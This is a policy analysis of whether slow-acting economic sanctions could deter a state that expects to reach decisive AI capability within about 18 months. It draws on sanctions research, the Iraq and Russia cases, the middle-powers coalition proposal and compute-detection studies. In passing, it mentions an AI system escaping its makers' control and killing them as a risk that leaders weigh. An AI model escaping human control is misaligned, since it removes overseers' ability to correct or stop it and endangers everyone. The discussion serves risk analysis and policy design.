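# Slow Sanctions and Fast AI: Can Economic Penalties Deter a State That Expects Decisive Capability Soon?

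## The argument and its five premises

Proposals for an international agreement to limit advanced AI often make economic sanctions the first penalty for a state that breaks the rules. One objection is that sanctions work too slowly. Suppose a state signs such an agreement and then starts a forbidden training programme. Its leaders expect to finish in 18 months and to have a system that gives them a decisive advantage over every other state. The other signatories have threatened severe sanctions, but these would take three years to hurt badly.

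If the sanctions start on the first day and grow evenly heavier over the three years, they will have reached half their full weight when the programme finishes. By then the state will have lost about as much as four and a half months of full sanctions would have cost it. If its leaders think the capability is worth more than that, and that nobody will be able to enforce the rest of the sanctions afterwards, the threat gives them little reason to hold back.

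The state that breaks the agreement is the *violator*, and the state or coalition that threatens or imposes sanctions is the *sender*. The *threshold* is the level of AI capability that the violator believes would give it a decisive advantage, and the 18 months are its *time to threshold*. The three years are the *build-up period*, which runs from the first penalty until sanctions do their full economic damage. A real sender would also need time to notice the violation and choose a response, so the case above makes sanctions look faster than they would be.

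### What an agreement would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task, until developers can build it without risks such as human extinction. The agreement would forbid training runs above set limits on compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and research that they class as dangerous, but people could keep using existing AI applications. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists sanctions and asset restrictions against states that build superintelligence anyway, with narrow cyber or military operations if other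 methods fail. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not yet exist.

Any such agreement would most need the United States and China, which have opened a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two countries have announced no binding limit on developing frontier AI. VOA reported that the written statements from the talks leave out even the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how that understanding would work.

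So no state can yet break a treaty of this kind, and the timing argument is about hypothetical violations of proposed ones.

### Threats, punishment and denial

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or property that governments place on another state to change what it does. They range from a freeze on the foreign bank accounts of a few officials to a ban on nearly all trade. Some affect the target overnight, while others work slowly as it loses customers, credit and spare parts. Sanctions episodes commonly last for years.

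A sender can succeed by threatening sanctions without imposing them. If the threat persuades a state not to build a forbidden programme, nobody bears the economic losses, and the success leaves little evidence. Senders tend to impose sanctions after the threat has already failed. The timing argument is about the threat, because it concerns leaders deciding whether to start a programme when no penalty is in force and they have only an expectation of what the penalties will be.

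That expectation has to be credible. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that an international regime of restraint probably needs states to believe that others will detect violations and respond to them. It raises the worry that leaders would avoid the most extreme responses, such as military force, but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules on others. This is a fair answer to doubts about the sender's will, but it doesn't solve the timing problem, because a violator that is sure sanctions will come could still go ahead if it is also sure they will come too late.

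Compelling a state to stop something is also usually harder than deterring it from starting, because its leaders have by then spent money and staked their reputations, and they would have to back down in public. AI adds another difficulty because a trained model is a set of files. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle its centrifuges, but it is much harder for them to confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. If deterrence fails, the sender therefore has only until the programme is complete to compel the state to stop, and after that there may be little it can reverse.

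The most important distinction for the argument is between punishment, which penalises a violation, and denial, which makes the violation slower or less likely to succeed. A general embargo on a country's exports is nearly pure punishment, at least in the short run, whereas a ban on selling it AI chips costs it some money and also deprives its AI programme of hardware it needs. Governments already use denial in AI, even without a treaty to enforce. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The timing argument is mainly an argument against punishment and needs a separate premise to address denial.

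### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Serious costs arrive late. Sanctions do most of their damage only after a long build-up period.
2. The violator expects to cross the threshold sooner than that.
3. The violator expects costs to matter little after the crossing, because its new advantage will let it end the sanctions or live with them easily.
4. The violator expects to gain more from the crossing than it loses before it.
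5. The sanctions do not themselves delay the crossing.

Therefore the threat of sanctions will not deter the violator.

Each premise rules out a way in which the threat might still work. If the sanctions in the opening case reached full weight in the first week, the violator would bear nearly 18 months of full sanctions before it finished, about four times the cost under the gradual build-up. If the sanctions still built up slowly but the violator expected to need six years, it would go through the whole build-up and three more years at full weight. The total cost before it finished would equal four and a half years of full sanctions, twelve times the original figure.

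A violator might go ahead even so if it valued a decisive advantage highly enough, but timing would then be irrelevant. The claim would be that the gain is too large for any economic penalty, fast or slow, to outweigh. This is easy to confuse with the argument about delay because the state accepts sanctions in both cases, but the two call for different remedies. Faster sanctions would help against a violator that is counting on the delay, but not against one that would accept the full penalty anyway.

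The argument depends heavily on the expectation that costs fade after the crossing, because a delayed penalty can still do harm. If the violator expected the sender to keep full sanctions in place for a decade after the crossing, the slow start would reduce the total cost only a little. The violator must therefore believe that the crossing changes who can impose costs on whom. Leaders might think that their new systems will make their economy independent of foreign trade, or that other states will be too frightened, or too eager for access to the technology, to keep up the embargo. The argument requires the violator to expect a small *residual penalty*, which is the share of sanctions costs that continues after the crossing.

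The argument also requires the expected gain from going ahead to outweigh the expected loss. This premise can fail even when the others hold. Leaders must discount the gain by the chance that the programme fails, that a rival steals the result or that the system escapes their control, so a state with a weak programme could judge the gamble a poor one even if sanctions would be slow. The comparison also depends on how much the state would lose by keeping to the agreement. Leaders who trust the other signatories to comply give up only the advantage they might have won, but leaders who suspect that a rival is already cheating may think they are choosing between winning and losing.

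The last premise assumes that the violator's schedule is fixed. Suppose that cutting off its chips stretches the 18 months to four years. The general sanctions then have time to take full effect before the violator reaches decisive capability, so it can no longer expect to finish first. The delay also gives other states time for non-trade measures. A violator that foresees this has a reason not to start, so denying it chips can deter it as well as slow it down.

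### Beliefs and facts

A state may be wrong to expect that it will cross the threshold early, that the costs will fade and that it will gain overall. A state that thinks it is 18 months from the threshold when the true figure is ten years will break the agreement just as readily as a state that is right. Sanctions will then have enough time to work, and the violator will regret its choice, but deterrence will have failed and the sender will have to compel the state to stop. Conversely, a state that could cross in 18 months, but whose leaders think the technology is decades off or do not believe in decisive advantages, has no special reason to dismiss a threat of sanctions.

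Even a good forecast of AI progress therefore does not settle whether sanctions would deter. Deterrence also depends on what a small number of leaders believe about that progress, and they may hear about it from optimistic programme managers. The sender has to guess what those leaders believe.

Public remarks are some guide to what a leader believes, though a poor one. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after the Shenzhen meeting Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". Taken literally, this is the belief the timing argument requires, that there is one prize and little matters after somebody has taken it. Yet Frudd also reports Trump saying that he is open to reasonable regulation of AI so long as it does not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", which suggests that he still counts economic losses in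 the ordinary way. He made both remarks for an audience, and neither was about sanctions. They do suggest that one person can hold a winner-takes-all view and still care about economic losses in the same week, and it is unclear which would govern a decision to break a treaty.

The slow build-up of sanctions and their effect on the programme's speed can be checked against evidence. Past sanctions have left a record, and engineers can estimate what a programme loses when its chips stop arriving. The violator still acts on its own beliefs about these matters, and it could underestimate a chip embargo and realise its mistake too late. But it can study the same record as the sender, so the two sides' estimates are likely to be closer together than their guesses about the value of a machine that nobody has yet built.

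### The exchange over the middle-powers proposal

Much of this argument came up in late 2025, in a discussion of a plan that does not assume American or Chinese cooperation at the start. Gabriel Alfour and a user called Eva B. announced the plan in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes the underlying paper to two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI.

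In this plan, middle powers are states that can neither compete seriously in a race to superintelligence nor make a superpower stop by acting alone. The announcement that Eva B shares describes their present position as a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it will respect their sovereignty once it has won. Under the plan, they would instead form a coalition whose members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state outside the coalition's verification scheme continued with increasingly dangerous AI research, the members would together escalate penalties from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as tantamount to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement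 would take effect once its members made up at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.

A superpower that defied this coalition would be breaking rules it had never signed, but it would face much the same decision as the violator in the opening case. The coalition's task would be harder in one respect, because American and Chinese companies are already building frontier AI. The middle powers would have to compel a halt to some of that work as well as deter the next steps. In their favour, the export restrictions would apply to non-members from the start, so that part of the plan would not have to wait for anyone to detect a violation.

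One commenter objected that if American or Chinese leaders believe superintelligence is two to five years away, "they'll absorb enormous economic costs for a shot at decisive advantage". Alex Amadori of ControlAI, who helped write the proposal, called the objection reasonable and said it was why the proposal included stronger measures, such as the right of self-defence. He said he would be surprised if the coalition came together so fast that it never had to carry out any of its threats. He thought that in the darker scenarios, the harshest economic measures could still slow the superpowers' AI programmes and give middle powers time to seriously pursue military deterrence.

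Amadori thus grants most of the argument. He does not claim that sanctions would take effect early, or that the superpowers would misjudge the prize. He disputes the fifth premise, that sanctions do not affect the programme's schedule. In his account, sanctions only need to slow the work until something stronger is ready, rather than change leaders' minds. The announcement makes nearly the same concession, warning that even complete economic isolation may not be enough once superpowers think superintelligence is within reach. It concludes that the coalition should form early, while diplomatic and economic pressure may still suffice.

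The commenter's range of two to five years also covers rather different situations. If sanctions take three years to reach full weight, a superpower that expected to need two years would reach decisive capability before then. One that expected to need five would first face two years of full sanctions. The commenter may well be right that leaders would accept that too, but in the five-year case the objection depends much more on the size of the prize than on the slowness of sanctions.

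The same commenter doubted that the coalition would hold, since the United States could press its members one at a time and reward those who defected early. Amadori called this a good point that there had not been time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. Leicht makes a similar criticism more forcefully, granting that the plan correctly identifies how much force its goal would take but objecting that it is an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and that it richly rewards any middle power that leaves. Defection may be a bigger threat to the coalition than timing, but the timing argument is separate and would apply even if no member ever left.

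Amadori has another reply, which concerns the gain. In a different discussion he denied that people in power must find superintelligence irresistible. He argued that whether it tempts them depends heavily on whether anyone has told them about the risk of extinction, because a system that escapes its makers' control gives them no power and probably kills them. Leaders who believed this would see nothing to gain, so slow sanctions would be enough because hardly any would be needed. But this reasoning is least likely to hold for a violator. If fear of superintelligence led a state to sign, then by the time it starts a forbidden programme it has either stopped being afraid or become more afraid that someone else will get there first.

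## How long sanctions take to hurt and to change policy

The first premise of the argument is that sanctions do most of their damage only after a long build-up. Sanctions do go on for years, as people who believe this usually point out, but an episode can last that long even when most of the damage comes in the first month.

Three durations of sanctions are easy to confuse. The *build-up period* ends when the economic damage stops growing. The *compliance time* runs from the first penalty until the target changes its policy, if it ever does. The *episode* runs from the day the sender imposes sanctions to the day it lifts them, for whatever reason. For example, a country could lose a tenth of its output within weeks, refuse to change its policy, and wait ten years for the sender to give up. The build-up period would be short and the episode long, and there would be no compliance time because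 the country never complied.

A government deciding whether to start a forbidden programme weighs the damage it expects to suffer before the programme is finished, so deterrence depends on how quickly sanctions hurt. The time they take to change policy matters later, if the threat has failed and the sender is trying to stop a programme already running.

### What the length of an episode measures

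The figures that people quote most often come from a collection of cases that the economist Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott have extended over several editions. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, gives averages for the 204 episodes in the third edition: successes lasted 4.4 years and failures 8.5. He counts an episode as a success if the sender got at least part of what it wanted and sanctions made a substantial contribution, and about a third of episodes pass that test. In an earlier edition with 116 cases, more than half of the successes took two years or more, as van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk (1995) point out in *Why do sanctions need time to work?*

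Most of those successes would have come too late to stop a violator that had already started its programme and needed 18 months to finish. The durations are a poor guide to when the economic damage begins, because they run from when the sender imposes sanctions to when one side gives up, and the damage could begin at any point in between. The figure for failures is even less informative, since it mostly measures how long the sender persisted. About one in three of the failed sanctions in the earlier edition lasted a year or less, because the sender dropped them while the target carried on as before.

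The Global Sanctions Data Base, the largest collection of cases today, covers 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that many end quickly and a few last for decades. Among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, those from the 1960s about nine, and those from the 2010s only 2.7. The recent average leaves out long episodes that are still going on, since sanctions imposed in 2016 could have ended by 2023 only if they were fairly short. The drop therefore doesn't show that sanctions have become four or five times faster.

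The older durations are also rough. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite a finding that arbitrary rounding overstates the length of nearly one episode in ten by a factor of four or more. It also isn't clear that duration predicts success at all. Van Bergeijk (2019), in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?*, describes a pooled analysis of 73 published estimates of how duration relates to success. On average, the published studies found that longer sanctions succeed less often, as theory predicts, but most of this effect came from publication bias (journals prefer large and significant results), and the genuine effect was very small. The gap between 4.4 and 8.5 years is therefore poor evidence that quick sanctions work better.

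### A model in which the pain comes first

Sanctions that succeed after three years are puzzling, because a target that knew how much they would hurt and knew that the sender would keep them up should either give in at once or never. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk built a model to explain the delay, in which the damage is greatest on the first day.

Suppose an embargo stops all of a country's trade. Its factories and workers are in the wrong industries, because they were producing exports while the country imported much of what it needed. This mismatch causes *transitory damage*, which shrinks by a fixed proportion each period as people and capital move into other industries. The embargo also causes *permanent damage*, because even a well-adapted closed economy is poorer than one that trades.

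If that were all, a target that refused on the first day would have no reason to give in later, when the sanctions hurt less. The second process in the model is learning. The target isn't sure that the sender will impose sanctions in the next period. Each period in which the sender does so raises the target's estimate of the chance that it will do so again. Over time the target therefore faces a smaller loss that it regards as more certain, and it complies after *t* periods if

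$$p_t\,(E + q\,\delta^t D) \;\ge\; G + (1-p_t)\,q\,\delta^t S$$

Here $p_t$ is the target's estimate of the chance of sanctions in the next period, $E$ is the permanent damage, and $D$ is the initial transitory damage. $\delta$ is the fraction of the transitory damage that remains after each period of adjustment. $G$ is the target's gain per period from the forbidden policy. $S$ is the target's benefit from specialising in what it produces best, which it keeps if sanctions don't come and gradually gives up as it adjusts. The factor $q$ converts amounts that shrink over time into an equivalent constant amount, and depends on $\delta$ and on how much the target cares about the future.

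In the authors' main example the target starts out thinking that sanctions are as likely as not. Permanent and transitory damage are both 1.5 units per period, the gain from defiance is 1 unit, the benefit of specialising is also 1, and four-fifths of the transitory damage survives each period. Working through the condition gives these figures:

| Periods of sanctions so far | Target's estimate of the chance of sanctions | Damage per period while sanctions last | Expected loss from defiance | Expected gain from defiance |
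|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.5 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 61% | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.0 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The target gives in after five periods, when the sanctions hurt a third less than they did at the start. It held out that long because of doubt about the sender. If it had initially put the chance of sanctions at about 57% or more, it would have complied before suffering any. If the permanent damage were 0.9 instead of 1.5, it would never comply, because after it had fully adjusted it would lose 0.9 units per period to gain 1.

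A long compliance time therefore does not prove that the build-up was long. But the model specifies only the order of events, not the length of a period, so five periods might be five months or five years.

A target that sees sanctions coming can also prepare for them. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk consider a target that expects sanctions at a known date and can rearrange its economy beforehand. In one of their examples, the target does best to wait until two periods before the sanctions begin, then start adjusting. Announcing the sanctions sooner doesn't bring compliance forward, and it makes compliance less likely because some of the transitory damage has passed by the time they begin. A state planning to break an AI agreement would be well placed to prepare in this way, because it knows when its programme will start and can find other suppliers and build up stocks while the sender still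 thinks it is complying.

The opposite view is that sanctions take effect slowly. Van Bergeijk and van Marrewijk cite several authors who held versions of it: sanctions hurt more the longer they last, more countries join the embargo as opinion turns against the target, and even tight sanctions need several years to have an impact. These claims are plausible, because the model leaves out stockpiles and worn-out machinery, both of which can make damage grow over time. A country with a year's supply of an essential part loses little until that supply runs out.

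Which view is right probably depends on what the sender cuts off. An embargo on oil exports cuts the target's income at once. A response published alongside Hufbauer's essay describes American sanctions from 2014 that stopped companies from supplying Russia with technology for shale, offshore and Arctic oil. Those sanctions did not stop production at existing fields and were meant to hurt in the medium to long term. The distinction will matter for controls on AI chips, because they leave a state with the chips it already has.

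The model fits the timing argument badly in one important respect. Its target gains a little from defiance every period, while the violator expects its entire gain at the end. Permanent damage eventually forces a stubborn target in the model to comply, but the violator doesn't expect to bear such damage for long.

### How fast output falls

The two views can be compared with year-by-year estimates of how sanctioned economies fared. *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2020) covers 158 countries between 1960 and 2016 and uses data from the Global Sanctions Data Base on sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the United Nations.

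Any such estimate is difficult because countries under sanctions tend to be in trouble already. A country at war might have had a recession anyway. Gutmann and colleagues therefore compared sanctioned countries with countries that a sender had threatened but not sanctioned, which are likely to have similar problems. They also checked whether growth was already falling in the three years before each episode, and found no significant decline. The comparison with threatened countries isn't perfect, since a threat may itself scare off investors and senders don't choose at random which threats to carry out.

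They found that sanctions reduced growth in output per head by 1.32 percentage points in the first year and 1.50 points in the second. After two years, output per head was about 2.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Growth did not fall comparably in later years, but the loss stayed roughly the same because output per head did not catch up, even in the three years after the sender lifted the sanctions.

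Foreign investors reacted fastest, with foreign direct investment 37% lower in the first year and 47% lower in the second. Sanctions significantly reduced growth in total investment and trade only in the second year, by about 5 and 4 percentage points respectively.

This looks like a build-up period of about two years, compared with three in this report's opening case. How the damage is spread over that period also matters. If output is 1.3% lower in the first year and 2.8% lower in the second, a violator that finishes after 18 months has suffered the equivalent of roughly eleven months of full sanctions, compared with four and a half months under the even three-year build-up. Annual data may make sanctions look slower than they are, because an embargo that began in October would have only three months to affect that year's output.

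FREE Policy Briefs' *The Effects of Sanctions* (2022) summarises a study by Neuenkirch and Neumeier that compared UN sanctions with proposed UN sanctions that a Security Council member vetoed. Sanctions initially reduced growth by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The effect then weakened but became statistically insignificant only after ten years. Since growth stayed lower throughout, the gap in output kept widening. If the effect began at 3 points and faded evenly to nothing over ten years, output would end up about 15% lower, with a little over a third of that gap open after two years.

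On those figures, UN sanctions take far longer to build up than the average episode in the newer study, but they do about twice as much damage in the first two years as the average episode does altogether. Sanctions can therefore build up slowly and still cause heavy early losses, which are the losses a violator in a hurry has to bear. Its leaders can't judge whether they could withstand the first 18 months from the fact that the damage is still growing in year eight.

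Neither study matches the 1995 model exactly. Growth should rebound after the initial fall if the transitory damage is large and adjustment is quick, but Gutmann and colleagues didn't find a rebound. Senders may have been tightening the sanctions while the targets adapted, so the two effects cancelled out. The newer study doesn't support the slow-poison view either, because the fall in growth is concentrated at the start.

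Political pressure may fade even where the economic loss doesn't. Van Bergeijk describes a study in which he and Sajjad Dizaji estimated how lost oil and gas income affected Iran's economy and political system. The losses pushed the country towards more democratic institutions, but this effect was significant only in the first two years and turned negative after six or seven. The result comes from one country and one statistical model, but it suggests that a sender's best chance comes early.

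These averages are a limited guide to sanctions over AI. Most of the sanctions in the newer study were far milder than the total isolation that proposals for AI agreements include as a last resort, and Hufbauer notes that in the great majority of cases the target was much smaller than the sender. An embargo on the United States or China would have no close precedent, and it might be more damaging and harder to sustain. Losing 2.8% of output would mean a recession, but a government that believed a decisive advantage was within reach would probably accept that loss, whether it came in the first month or the thirtieth.

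Senders also choose how quickly to escalate. Hufbauer advises imposing sanctions with maximum impact from the beginning, and he complains that American and European leaders have generally ignored this advice, preferring to start gently while they assemble a larger coalition. In cases with ambitious goals, he reports, successful sanctions cost their targets nearly ten times as much as failed ones. The middle-powers plan, which moves in steps from export controls to full isolation, largely goes against his advice. Gradual steps do have an advantage, since in the 1995 model the target learns from even partial sanctions that the sender is serious, but a sender facing an 18-month programme doesn't have a year to spend sending that signal.

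### Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN imposed a nearly complete embargo within four days. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, puts the damage at roughly half of Iraq's pre-war national product, far more than any other sanctions of the century had caused. These sanctions built up about as fast as a sender could hope.

Iraq still hadn't withdrawn from Kuwait in December 1990, when Hufbauer and Schott told the US Congress that the sanctions would eventually force it out, but that this could take more than a year. The American-led coalition went to war in January, so nobody found out whether they were right. Drezner writes that over the next eight years, Iraq gave way to UN demands only when military threats accompanied them.

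For a sender trying to stop an AI programme, the forecast is as worrying as the outcome. Even two experts who thought the sanctions would succeed spoke of a year or more, and the target was a mid-sized oil exporter that almost the whole world had cut off. A violator that needed 18 months to reach decisive capability might get most of the way before it gave in, even if the sender responded at once.

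The sanctions on Russia in 2022 also hit quickly. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. The rouble plunged, and the central bank raised its interest rate to 20% and restricted transfers of money abroad. By June the rouble was stronger than before the invasion and the interest rate was back to its pre-war level. The exchange rate overstated the recovery, because the restrictions and a collapse in imports were helping to hold the rouble up. Still, the financial panic that might have made a threat of sanctions effective lasted a few months at most.

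Trade adapted more slowly. Felbermayr and colleagues cite figures showing that China and India bought about 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in the first quarter of 2023, up from 26% in 2021. They also cite researchers who estimate that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey became much cheaper after the invasion, by more than ordinary rerouting would explain. Those researchers think the extra trade might cancel out Russia's losses and even leave it better off. That seems optimistic for Russia, since it compares estimated gains with some trading partners to estimated losses with others, but it is plausible that the extra trade offset some of the losses.

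The sanctions on Russia built up quickly, and then part of the damage wore off. Russia could still trade with two of the world's largest economies, while Iraq had almost nobody left to trade with. A superpower that broke an AI agreement would probably be closer to Russia's position, because it too would have some willing customers. Its leaders could reasonably expect a bad first few months followed by some relief. Their argument for accepting sanctions would then depend more on their ability to adapt than on the delay before sanctions hurt.

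Neither case tests deterrence, because both governments had already sent in their armies when the sanctions arrived. Felbermayr and colleagues say that sanctions seldom stop a military operation once it has begun. In 2022 most specialists expected that severe sanctions on Russia would not stop the invasion, but supported them anyway, partly because punishing one invasion might discourage the next.

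### Threats that work before anyone imposes sanctions

That hope points to a serious problem with the first premise. A government that expects many years of sanctions may give in as soon as it hears the threat, however slowly the sanctions would build up. Slow sanctions could therefore be excellent deterrents, and the record of imposed sanctions wouldn't show it because it leaves out cases where the threat was enough.

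Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that the record is misleading in this way. In the simplest bargaining model, both governments know each other's costs and can divide whatever they are arguing about as finely as they like. The sender threatens sanctions only if the target would rather concede than face them. The target then concedes as soon as it is threatened, so every threat succeeds and no sender has to impose sanctions.

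Senders do impose sanctions in practice, and Drezner explains this by arguing that some assumption of the simple model fails. One side may have misjudged the other's resolve or may not trust the other to keep a bargain, or the prize may be impossible to divide. An AI violation could involve all three problems, since a decisive advantage is hard to share and a promise to delete a model is hard to check. But if Drezner is right in general, most targets in studies of imposed sanctions had already heard the threat and decided to endure the sanctions, so the 4.4-year average for successes comes largely from unusually stubborn targets.

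Successful threats are difficult to count because governments make many of them in private and neither side has much reason to publicise the result. Only five of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer collection ended at the threat stage, and its compilers rated four of the five as complete successes. Five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, so Drezner turned to disputes in which the United States had threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection, where threats were easier to observe. A significant number of these disputes ended before any sanctions began, and they produced significantly larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

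He found a similar gap in records of Russian pressure on other countries in the 1990s. A standard list contained five cases of imposed sanctions, 40% of them successful. His own list, which included threats, had 39 cases, 59% of them successful. Felbermayr and colleagues report the same pattern in a larger dataset, where targets changed their policies in more than half of all cases once the researchers counted threats.

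Disputes over fishing nets and import quotas may be a poor guide to how states respond to sanctions when a decisive military advantage is at stake. Drezner replies that many security cases involve modest demands, and that asking a country to rewrite its domestic laws is a significant demand. Both points are fair, but a state that expects to dominate the world would believe it had far more to lose by conceding than a government defending its import quotas.

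Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, though the evidence is thin. Hufbauer notes that in the 1970s the threat of sanctions alone dissuaded South Korea and Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons. A sender would want an AI agreement to work the same way, with states complying before any penalty is imposed. But South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for their security, so the threat came from a protector they could hardly do without.

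In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner argues that a target considers future disputes as well as the present one. If it expects many conflicts with the sender, giving in now weakens its position in all of them, because it hands over something useful and shows that it will yield. An ally worries much less about this. The paradox is that senders are most eager to threaten adversaries, who concede least. Where both sides expect conflict, he predicts moderate concessions at best, and only when sanctions would hurt the target far more than the sender. Drezner (1998) had already tested the idea statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and reported strong support.

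Hufbauer reports that sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where sender and target had been on cordial terms and in 18% where they had been antagonists. He adds that most of the partial successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Drezner cites six statistical studies that found no significant benefit from military threats, but those studies covered friends as well as enemies, so both observations could be true.

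For the United States and China, the 18% is the more relevant number, though it mostly covers sanctions that were imposed rather than only threatened. The success rate for threats between adversaries is unknown. It could be much higher, because some governments avoid actions they expect to be sanctioned for, and datasets don't include those cases.

An AI agreement might also soften the conflict that Drezner describes. A government that abandons a forbidden programme gives up an advantage over its rival, but it would not fall behind if the rival is keeping to the same limits, though it would lose some reputation for toughness. But a government that has started such a programme may well doubt that its rival is complying.

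So the first premise matters less than it seemed to for a government in South Korea's position in the 1970s. South Korea had no reason to think that a bomb would free it from needing American trade and protection, whereas the violator in the timing argument thinks its programme will free it from a very similar dependence.

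## The delay between a violation and the first penalty

In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" Most of the debate was about how to catch a state that tested in secret, and Iklé thought it neglected how to respond once a state was caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that good inspectors will not deter a country that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé had made much the same point in a 1960 study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, which argued that the risk of detection deters only a violator that fears the consequences will outweigh its gains.

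In the timing argument, the violator plans to finish before penalties hurt, so a slow response helps the violator. The *response delay* is the time from the start of the violation until the first penalty takes effect. In that time, the sender has to detect the violation, attribute it to a government, decide on a penalty and impose it.

The opening case assumed an 18-month programme, sanctions that grow evenly over three years, and no delay in responding. If the sender takes six months to respond, the sanctions have only 12 months to grow before the programme finishes, and the violator loses the equivalent of two months of full sanctions instead of four and a half. The delay takes up a third of the 18 months but removes more than half of the cost, because the sanctions never reach the level they would have had in the last six months. If sanctions applied in full as soon as they were imposed,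 the same delay would remove only a third of the cost, so a late start weakens slow sanctions more than quick ones.

### Finding the programme and proving whose it is

Detection time depends mainly on where the violator puts its chips. If it uses a declared data centre, inspectors and cameras may already be there. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. They expect close monitoring of declared sites to be enough, because in the worst case the authorities can cut the power to a whole building.

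Hidden sites are harder to detect. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a search by the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and found those housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could link 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

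The search gets harder still if a dangerous model comes to need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a programme that needs 10,000 chips when the agreement begins would need about 1,100 two years later, and satellites might never find it. The draft bans the research behind this trend, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could break the ban unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips. Only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, so if the parties track every one from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors can concentrate on what states concealed at the start.

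Once inspectors find an undeclared data centre, the sender must show what the chips are doing and for whom. MIRI's draft shortens this step by banning any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, so an accuser needs to prove only that the chips exist. Severe sanctions would probably require more evidence, because a government could blame a rogue company and promise to close it down.

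Other states also have to believe the accuser. Roberts thinks Iklé underestimated this difficulty. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. The United States later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that anyone had made weapons there. Roberts says many allies came to regard American evidence as unreliable, though he adds that some must have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

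### Deciding and carrying out the decision

Governments can reach a decision within days when there is little doubt about what happened and who did it, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait. In less obvious cases, Iklé expected even the injured country to hesitate, because it might value its long-term policies more than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. Countries that a violation doesn't threaten have still less reason to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. MIRI would answer that superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. If governments believed this, they would have more reason to act on violations elsewhere.

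Governments can threaten sanctions much faster than they can decide on them. The United States threatened sanctions in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After such a threat, officials still have to choose targets, find the legal authority and work out what the sanctions would cost their own companies. If they go ahead, they often give businesses weeks or months to wind down existing contracts, so the penalty may not take effect immediately.

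### The year of warning in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers tried to allow for all these stages. They focused on *breakout time*, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. Before the deal, American officials estimated this at two or three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year throughout the deal's first decade. Within that year, inspectors would have to notice the breakout, governments would have to agree on a response, and the response would have to stop Iran.

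Former CIA director Michael Hayden, former International Atomic Energy Agency deputy head Olli Heinonen and Iran specialist Ray Takeyh argued in March 2015 that a year might be too short. American agencies could spend months confirming a suspicion, and diplomats would then have to argue the case abroad. Restored sanctions would need more time to damage Iran's economy.

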